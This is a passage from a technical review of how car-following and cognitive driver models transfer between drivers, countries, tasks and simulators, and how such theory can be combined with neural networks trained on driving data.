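| Treats the driver alone, independent errors | 15.6 m/s | 2.51 s |
| Learns from the other drivers, lasting errors | 18.9 m/s | 2.59 s |
| Treats the driver alone, lasting errors | 15.7 m/s | 2.58 s |

The estimated time gap hardly changes, because every second of following provides information about it, but the estimated desired speed ranges from 56 to 107 km/h. Zhang and Sun report that with a strong prior, the estimate stays close to the value the modeller assumed. The Stuttgart recordings had the same weakness. For two of the three drivers, the fitted desired speed on a city street was about 250 km/h, because that was the highest value the program allowed.

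Data from other drivers still help when a driver's own recording is short. In a hierarchical model, each driver has their own parameter values, drawn from a distribution for the whole group. Suppose the group's time gaps centre on 1.2 s with a spread of 0.3 s, and a short recording gives an estimate of 2.0 s for a new driver, give or take 0.6 s. Weighting each figure by its precision gives 1.36 s. If a longer recording gave 2.0 s to within 0.15 s, the combined estimate would be 1.84 s, because the group matters less as evidence about the driver accumulates. For a new country, though, the modeller has to decide whether the old group is the right one to use.

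Measuring the value separately ought to settle the matter, and the Shanghai study tried this. Besides fitting the IDM, the team estimated five of its values by direct observation of the same drivers:

| Value | Fitted average | Observed average | Correlation across drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 0.88 s | 1.80 s | 0.44 |
| Desired speed | 106 km/h | 82 km/h | 0.33 |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.84 m/s² | 2.14 m/s² | 0.33 |
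| Standstill gap | 1.56 m | 3.15 m | 0.21 |
| Comfortable braking | 0.82 m/s² | 3.15 m/s² | −0.07 |

(The study prints the same observed average, 3.1474, for the standstill gap and for comfortable braking, so one of them may be a misprint.)

Drivers who kept longer gaps tended to get larger fitted time gaps, but the observed gaps account for only about a fifth of the variation in the fitted ones. For comfortable braking, the observed and fitted values were unrelated. Putting the observed values into the equation made its predictions significantly worse. The fitted values evidently compensate for some of the equation's errors. That would also explain why average "reaction time" differed between two of the other equations the team fitted, at 0.65 s in one and 1.22 s in the other, for the same people on the same roads.

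These values come from car-following equations, which were never meant as serious psychology. A looming threshold measured in a laboratory is more plausibly a fact about the driver, but accumulation models also have identifiability problems. In a model with one threshold, starting the accumulation closer to the threshold has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A stand-alone model can also estimate only the total time for seeing and moving, not the time for each.

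### Between countries

The IDM was designed around German motorway traffic, but with refitted parameters it describes Shanghai drivers about as well as it describes the three drivers in Stuttgart. It also did better in Shanghai than four other models. This is reasonable evidence that the structure of a simple car-following model can carry over between countries.

Evidence about the values themselves is much weaker. The published estimates invite a comparison:

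| Drivers | Time gap | Standstill gap | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 on Shanghai expressways, average | 0.9 s | 1.6 m | 0.8 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 3 on a Stuttgart street, range | 1.1–1.4 s | 1.5–2.8 m | 1.0–1.6 m/s² | 0.6–3.2 m/s² |
| 10 car drivers on German highways, fitted together | 1.1 s | 2.8 m | 0.4 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |

The estimates are weak evidence that Shanghai drivers follow more closely than Germans. The roads differ, the German samples are tiny, and all the German time gaps fall between 0.36 and 1.43 s, the range that covers 90% of the Shanghai estimates.

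The fitting method alone can produce differences of this size. Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the IDM to the same Stuttgart drive in more than one way. When they compared the model's acceleration with the driver's at each moment, they got a time gap of 1.02 s and a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s². When they simulated the whole drive and compared the simulated gaps with the real ones, they got 1.27 s and 1.46 m/s². A difference between countries is therefore weak evidence that their drivers differ, unless the same method produced both figures.

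Treiber and Kesting assume that Americans and Germans drive differently and that the contrast with China is greater still. They may well be right, but they offer this as a reason for recalibrating models and do not measure it. The data for a fair comparison exist in a collection of drone recordings from the United States, Germany and China. Wei and colleagues used this collection, but their test covered only one Chinese highway.

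Pedestrians provide more direct evidence of national differences. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018) analysed people waiting at traffic lights in France and Japan, treating the first person to step off the kerb separately from those who followed. It identified three crossing processes, which occurred while the light was red, just before it turned green and after it turned green. Country of residence influenced the first pedestrian's decision on both red and green. A model fitted in one of these countries would therefore need new parameter values in the other. The analysis cannot identify which parameters would change, because stronger respect for rules and greater fear of traffic would both keep people on the kerb.

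The best result with unchanged parameter values comes from a Canadian test of the collision-avoidance model behind ReD. The model had been tuned partly on drivers in Leeds, and it largely matched drivers in Guelph. But the test covers two countries with similar traffic, and the team had to supply the relevant traffic rule.

Prospect theory has had the widest international test of any theory used in these models. In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and most of the patterns reappeared, often in weaker form. The results support using the same general shape of risk preference in different countries, but because the questions were about money, they do not supply a loss weight for car-following. Hamdar and colleagues found that this weight varies widely even between drivers on one American highway.

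### Between tasks

If a driver's caution is a stable trait, a threshold fitted to left turns should help to predict overtaking, but research on simpler tasks gives reason to doubt this. In a 2022 paper, Eckstein and colleagues fitted the same family of learning models to three learning tasks that 291 people aged 8 to 30 did in one session. How randomly people chose carried over between tasks to some extent, but how fast they learned did not. In some cases the learning rate rose with age in one task and fell in another. The learning rate evidently represented different things in different tasks, even though it had the same name in each model.

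Driving studies show a similar pattern, sometimes within a single manoeuvre. Because response times in Zgonnikov and colleagues' left-turn experiment depended on the oncoming car's time to arrival and not on its distance, their model lowers its threshold as the time to arrival runs out. *How Sure is the Driver?* reports a second left-turn experiment in which response time did rise with distance. The old formula could not produce this, whatever its values, so the researchers replaced it with

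$$b(t)=\pm\frac{b_0}{1+e^{-k\,(g(t)-\theta_{\text{crit}})}}$$

where $b(t)$ is the threshold, $b_0$ its highest level, $k$ sets how sharply it falls, and $g(t)$ combines the time to arrival with the distance. The threshold stays near $b_0$ while the gap is large, is half that when $g$ reaches $\theta_{\text{crit}}$, and approaches zero as the car arrives. Changing an equation counts against the hope in a way that changing a value does not. The two experiments did differ in one respect that may matter, since the second hid the junction from view until the decision could begin.

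Bontje and colleagues' review describes several more cases. Huang and colleagues fitted a separate set of values to each of their three simulated emergencies. Even then, their model captured who would steer after the car ahead braked but not after another car cut in. In two other papers, one on yellow lights and one on pedestrians, people needed the least evidence at intermediate times to arrival and more at shorter and longer ones. If the threshold measures caution, then caution depends heavily on the situation. The falling thresholds in the formulas above cannot reproduce this U shape.

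Some results are more encouraging. Mohammad and colleagues modelled drivers deciding whether to overtake, and found that those going faster began with a bias towards overtaking. When they refitted the model to a new experiment, this bias again improved the fit, but the falling threshold they had also first assumed proved unnecessary. Pekkanen and colleagues applied a model of pedestrian crossing to a second dataset by re-estimating only two of its values, which is close to the ideal. Tian and colleagues reused earlier values without refitting, and their accumulation model matched people's behaviour in fewer conditions than a model with a simple perceptual threshold did. This is clearer evidence against the reused values than against accumulation itself.

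The strongest case for shared parameter values is Markkula and colleagues' model of drivers and pedestrians. The team used a population of parameter sets that had passed earlier tests to predict 7,200 crossing trials, without fitting them to those trials. The finished model predicted that people would cross either early or when a yielding car had nearly stopped, and seldom in between. Because this prediction describes a group, it leaves open whether any one set of values describes the same person in both the earlier tests and the crossing trials.

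### From the simulator to the road

People in a simulator cannot get hurt, see a flat image and are often told what to aim for. A looming threshold might stay the same in a real car, since it depends mainly on the eye, but the weight a driver gives to risk could easily change.

The glance model by Jokinen and colleagues was tested on real roads with its simulator settings unchanged. It correctly predicted the direction in which speed and steering assistance would change drivers' glances, but it overestimated the effect of the assistance. The drivers were also different people, so a mismatch could come from the simulator or from the sample. A cleaner test would fit the model to people in a simulator and then predict the same people's glances in their own cars.

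Most accumulation models have been tested only in the laboratory. Only seven of the 28 publications in the review used data from real traffic or compared a model with published figures from real traffic.

### How well each parameter travels

For most parameters the evidence covers one kind of move and is silent on the others:

| Parameter | Evidence for transfer | Evidence against or missing |
|---|---|---|
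| Time gap in the IDM | Holds for one driver on other stretches of road | Differs between drivers; no comparison of countries by one method |
| Desired speed in the IDM | None from recordings of close following | The data often cannot identify it |
| Comfortable braking in the IDM | None | Unrelated to observed braking |
| Accumulation threshold | Generalised to new conditions in some experiments | Changes with the situation, and its formula changed between two left-turn studies |
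| Speed-dependent bias in overtaking | Reappeared in a second experiment | Untested in other manoeuvres |
| Surprise threshold and accumulation rate behind ReD | Unchanged from earlier emergencies to a Canadian junction | Untested outside simulators and in very different traffic |
| Weight on safe driving in the glance model | Right direction on real roads | Wrong size of effect |
| Loss weight | Pattern of choices about money held in 19 countries | Untested between countries in driving |
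| Looming threshold by age or experience | None in the accumulation models reviewed | Untested |

Rahmani and colleagues are right that meaningful parameters make transfer easier to attempt and its failures easier to diagnose. Their stronger suggestion, that the meaning makes transfer principled, holds only where someone has shown that the parameter measures the quantity it is named after. Few studies have tried to show this, and the Shanghai comparison gave poor results.

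### Retraining a network for a new place

Learned models also lose accuracy in new places. In the *STEP* comparison, the four networks made much larger path errors on German roundabouts when trained only on mostly American data, but their predictions of which gaps drivers would take lost much less accuracy.

Comparing this result with that of a refitted theory-based model would be unfair, because the networks were given no local data, while the IDM was given 15 minutes from each Shanghai driver. The equivalent step for a network is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on recordings from the new place. A developer can prepare for some differences without local recordings, for instance by mirroring every map and path before moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic. Local habits, such as how assertively drivers enter a roundabout, have to be learned from local recordings.

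How many hours this takes for a new country is not well established. The self-play agents described earlier gained no further realism from more than 30 minutes of human driving, which hints that it may not take many. But those agents were trained and tested on the same kind of American roads, and their realism score mostly reflects ordinary driving.

Rare errors would take far more data. Suppose drivers respond late in 3% of hard-braking events at home, and a developer wants to know whether the rate abroad is 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 670 such events from the new country. This applies both to fine-tuning and to a cognitive model whose parameter values are estimated from the same events. But a cognitive model's values could also come from camera recordings of how long local drivers look away from the road,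 which they do on every trip. If the model predicted the right rate of late responses from those glances, it would need no crashes and very little hard braking from the new country. A developer could check this by predicting the rate from the glances alone and comparing it with the actual rate in the 670 events.

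## Can theory be built into models that learn at scale?

A developer entering a new country could fine-tune a network on recordings of local traffic and use recordings of local drivers' glances to limit what the network can see at each moment. Rahmani and colleagues favour this sort of combination and propose building processing delays and attention limits into neural networks, much as physics-informed models build in equations of motion. The network would learn about junctions, bus stops and local habits, and the theory would add causes of error that are rare in recordings.

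The systems built so far are small, and most of their results leave it unclear how much the theory contributes.

### Cognitive limits inside a network

Evidence accumulation is awkward to build into a neural network because the driver brakes only when the evidence reaches a threshold. Suppose evidence arrives at 1 unit per second, the threshold is 1, and the model runs in steps of 0.1 s, so the driver brakes at step 10. If evidence arrived 5% faster, the total would be 0.945 after nine steps and 1.05 after ten, so the driver would still brake at step 10. Because the prediction doesn't change, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the rate.

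One remedy is to make the threshold gradual:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(E_t-a)/s}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the driver has responded by step $t$, $E_t$ is the evidence so far, $a$ is the threshold and $s$ sets how gradual the threshold is. With $s = 0.05$, accumulating evidence 5% faster raises the probability that the driver has responded by step nine from 12% to 25%, a change that training can use to adjust the model.

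*Akkumula* (2025) builds accumulation models of drivers from spiking neural networks, whose units add up their input and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Programmers often train such networks with a "surrogate gradient", which is calculated as if the threshold were gradual, although the network still runs with a hard one. Other layers can then learn what counts as evidence, such as brake lights or a queue at an exit. That would partly answer the complaint that looming alone leaves out context.

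A network can also include limits on attention. Rahmani and colleagues describe work by Xia and colleagues, who predicted where drivers look and used the predictions to weight each part of the image. This helps to stop a network from learning false associations, such as one between a stopped car and a red light in the background. But a map of where drivers usually look is another average, and to simulate a crash, a modeller also needs to include the occasional glance at a phone.

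The left-turn model by Lian and colleagues learns a separate degree of rationality for each distance from the point where the paths cross. The team trained it on 70% of 819 video frames from two junctions in Florida. It correctly predicted the driver's choice of acceleration in about 79% of the remaining frames. The oncoming driver's fitted rationality rose as the car neared the crossing point, while the turning driver's peaked 12 m before it.

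The choice of theory affected how the simulated drivers behaved, but training its parameters made little difference. In 1,000 runs from random starting positions, the trained model took 9.11 s on average to clear the junction, compared with 9.17 s with the untrained starting values and 10.20 s with a Nash equilibrium. The three versions had 19, 15 and 23 collisions respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance.

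The collisions may also have little to do with rationality. The turning car could brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needed 50 m to stop from the highest starting speed, 36 km/h, but every run began within 40 m of the crossing point. Lian and colleagues kept the version of their model that scored best on the test frames during training, so the 79% is somewhat inflated. They did not compare the model with a network that lacked the game theory.

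### A cognitive model as teacher

Theory can also enter through the training data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles:

1. They ran a cognitive model on about 100,000 gambling problems, far more than they could have put to people.
2. They trained a neural network to reproduce the cognitive model's answers.
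3. They continued training on a small set of real human choices, making only tiny adjustments so that the network kept most of what it had learned.

The cognitive model, BEAST, combines a gamble's expected value with several biased mental samples, such as one that assumes the worst outcome. The team tested the method on a 2015 prediction competition with human data for only 90 problems. When predicting the share of people who would choose a gamble, a network trained on the raw problems was typically off by 27 percentage points. BEAST alone was off by 10 points and the pretrained network by 7.

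This is good evidence that combining theory and learning can beat either one alone when data are scarce. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) instead gives a theory's predictions to a learned model as an extra input. It suggests that, with limited data, theories that predict better by themselves are likely to produce better combined models.

Rahmani and colleagues propose a similar approach for driving, in which cognitive architectures generate the rare errors that recordings lack. A model of drivers' glances could simulate a million hard-braking events, with late responses in 3% of them. A network could first train on these events to learn when and how people respond late, then learn ordinary driving from recordings.

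Real data would correct the cognitive model's mistakes only where there is enough of it. If drivers in heavy rain respond late 6% of the time and the cognitive model predicts 3%, a handful of recorded events will not reveal the error. The network would then be accurate in ordinary traffic but as wrong as the cognitive model in the rare events it was meant to learn.

Further training on recordings could also erase the simulated errors, since a network trained on almost no late responses learns to predict none. As an alternative to tiny adjustments, Bourgin and colleagues suggest keeping the theory's predictions as an extra term in the loss. Physics-informed models do this with the IDM, which pulls the network away from human error. Using a model of a driver who sometimes looks away would instead pull the network towards it.

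### Inferring what a driver ignored

A modeller can also start from recorded behaviour and work back to the driver's limits. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that drivers plan with only some of the objects around them in mind. Two of the authors also co-wrote the survey by Rahmani and colleagues. In their model, the probability that a driver attends to a set of objects $C$ is

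$$p(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(C)\Big)$$

$V(C)$ is how well a plan based on those objects alone would work in the real scene, and $|C|$ is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort. Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the set, such as the number of ice patches in it, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing such objects. A driver with a strongly negative bias towards noticing ice plans a path straight over it and may slide into a parked car. The method finds the biases that make the observed paths most likely.

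The team first tried it on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world. It recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car. If a plan that ignores the car is sure to hit it, drivers with biases of −20 and −50 both attend to the car almost every time, so their paths look the same. This is a problem for safety research, because the attention failures with the worst consequences are the hardest to infer from ordinary driving.

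A comparison with inverse reinforcement learning was more encouraging. That method assumes the driver sees everything, so it attributes odd behaviour to unusual goals. When it was fitted to a driver who tended to overlook ice, it could explain the paths only by inferring that the driver liked ice and chose more randomly. The driver it produced sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. Recorded behaviour can therefore sometimes separate what drivers overlook from what they want, though the team picked this scene to show it.

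They then tested the method on 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen by hand for their interactions. A network trained by self-play drove the car while the program hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. The method used 80 drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving each, to recover three biases in which vehicles drivers notice.

Using one pretrained network avoids planning again for every set of objects, but the number of sets still grows quickly. With 15 vehicles in view, there are 15 ways to attend to just one and 32,768 ways to attend to any combination. The model also keeps attention fixed for the whole drive, so it cannot simulate a driver who glances at a phone and then looks back at the road.

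Neither test used human drivers. Banerjee and colleagues generated the behaviour with the same model they then fitted, which is a necessary first check. Real drivers will also differ in ways the model leaves out, and the team names validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

### Adjusting the limits during an event

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* did use human drivers and estimates their limits while they drive. Its network learned to drive under many combinations of visual noise, aversion to looming and delay. During training, the program drew new values for these every half second and gave them to the network as inputs, so the model can simulate a slower driver without retraining.

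In use, the model keeps 20 guesses about the current driver. It simulates the last half second under each guess and gives more weight to those that match what the driver did, a technique called particle filtering. If the driver has not touched the pedals although the gap is closing, guesses with a long delay gain weight. The model then simulates the next three seconds using the weighted average of the guesses and warns if the simulation ends in a collision.

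The team recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 people in a simulator, many of whom had been watching a video, playing a phone game or reading when the car asked them to take over. For 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, they checked how early each model warned:

| Warning at least this early | Adaptive model | Network without cognitive parameters | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
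| 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model's lead is large, but these takeovers all ended in a collision, so a system that always warned would have scored 100%. The team did not report how often the model gave false alarms in the roughly 960 takeovers without a collision.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the network without cognitive parameters could not adapt to the driver either. A network with four adjustable inputs that had no cognitive meaning might have performed as well.

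The team used eye tracking to check whether the parameters measure what they are named for. On average, more than three quarters of the periods in which the model inferred unusually noisy vision overlapped with abnormal eye movements. But any overlap counted as a match, and one measure alone classified 35% of all moments as abnormal. Without a figure for how much overlap would occur by chance, the match is weak evidence that the model tracks perception.

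### Are the practical objections weakening?

Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. The takeover study evaluated only 200 collisions because its predictions took so much computation, but the amount of simulation is modest. Each update simulates 20 guesses for 5 steps and one prediction for 30, so ten updates a second need 1,300 steps. A simulator running 300,000 steps a second, the low end for current ones on a single graphics card, could run these updates for about 230 drivers in real time.

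Models without gradients are also getting easier to fit. In 2021 Alexander Fengler and colleagues described a method that simulates a cognitive model many times in advance and trains a neural network to estimate the probability of any response under any parameter values. Later fits are fast because they use the network instead of new simulations.

Data on where drivers look have improved less than the size of the datasets suggests. Rahmani and colleagues list 74 recorded drives in DR(eye)VE, over 1,200 videos in BDD-A and 2,000 accident videos in DADA-2000. The gaze data in BDD-A and DADA-2000 come from people who watched the videos in a laboratory, so they show what an observer noticed before each accident, but not whether the driver was looking at the road.

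The objection that people must write cognitive models by hand has weakened most. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as short Python functions and revises them based on how well they predict behaviour. Another system, SPICE, first trains neural networks to predict people's behaviour, then searches for simple equations that capture what the networks learned. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write several programs that could explain an agent's observed movements.

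Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, add checks on the models such a search can produce. Their system, DisCo, repeatedly varies and selects candidate models, rejecting those with an invalid structure and removing redundant parameters. In the accumulation model, for example, doubling the threshold, the drift and the noise together leaves every response time unchanged, so one of the three can be fixed. On three behavioural tasks, DisCo's models predicted about as well as models designed for each task. When the team removed part of the checking, the models broke known constraints on behaviour more often and agreed less consistently with separate cognitive measures.

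These systems work on psychological tasks and simple simulated worlds, but a similar one could draft rules for merging or roundabouts. It would still need evidence about rare errors, which ordinary recordings seldom contain. *Toward an automated science of the mind* also warns that a search can produce different programs that behave indistinguishably. Hand-written models have the same problem, and readable code does not solve it.

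### When a theory stops doing any work

Adding a cognitive component to a large network does not guarantee that the component will work as intended. Suppose a network feeds an evidence accumulator. Training might lead the earlier layers to output nothing until the moment when people usually brake, and then a single value three times the threshold. The accumulator would fire at once, without building up evidence over time, and the predictions could still be excellent. If a tester then halved the accumulator's input to simulate fog, the value would still exceed the threshold and the simulated driver would brake no later than before.

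Researchers could test this directly by training the same network with and without the cognitive component on 1%, 10% and 100% of the recordings, repeating each run from several random starting points. They would also need a version with an equally large component that has no psychological structure, to rule out the effect of extra parameters. They would then score late responses and collisions separately from ordinary driving. If the gap between versions closes in every category as the data grow, the theory only reduces the amount of data needed, but if it remains for rare events, the theory still improves predictions in a way that more recordings do not.

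Bourgin and colleagues ran the main part of this test for gambles. They collected 242,879 choices on about 13,000 problems, then compared networks with and without BEAST pretraining on the same held-out problems:

| Problems with human data used in training | Reduction in mean squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

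With about 100 problems, pretraining cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all of them, both networks ended at about 0.0095, although the pretrained one got there faster. Enough data can therefore make the theory redundant if the measure is average error. Mo and colleagues found that the advantage of a physics equation in car-following also shrank with more data.

How much data is enough depends on the behaviour being predicted. Even the largest driving datasets contain so few crashes that, for predicting crashes, they may still belong in the top row of the table. This assumes that ordinary driving teaches a network little about crashes, which a driving version of the test could check. The gambling results cannot test this assumption, because they are averaged over all the problems and do not show whether theory kept helping for longer with the unusual ones as the data grew.

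A driving version would also need many rare events in its test set. Suppose the network with the cognitive component identifies 60% of the drivers who are about to respond late and the network without it identifies 40%, with the same number of false alarms. Researchers would need about 100 late responses to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If 3% of drivers respond late, they would have to record more than 3,000 hard-braking events and keep all of them out of training.
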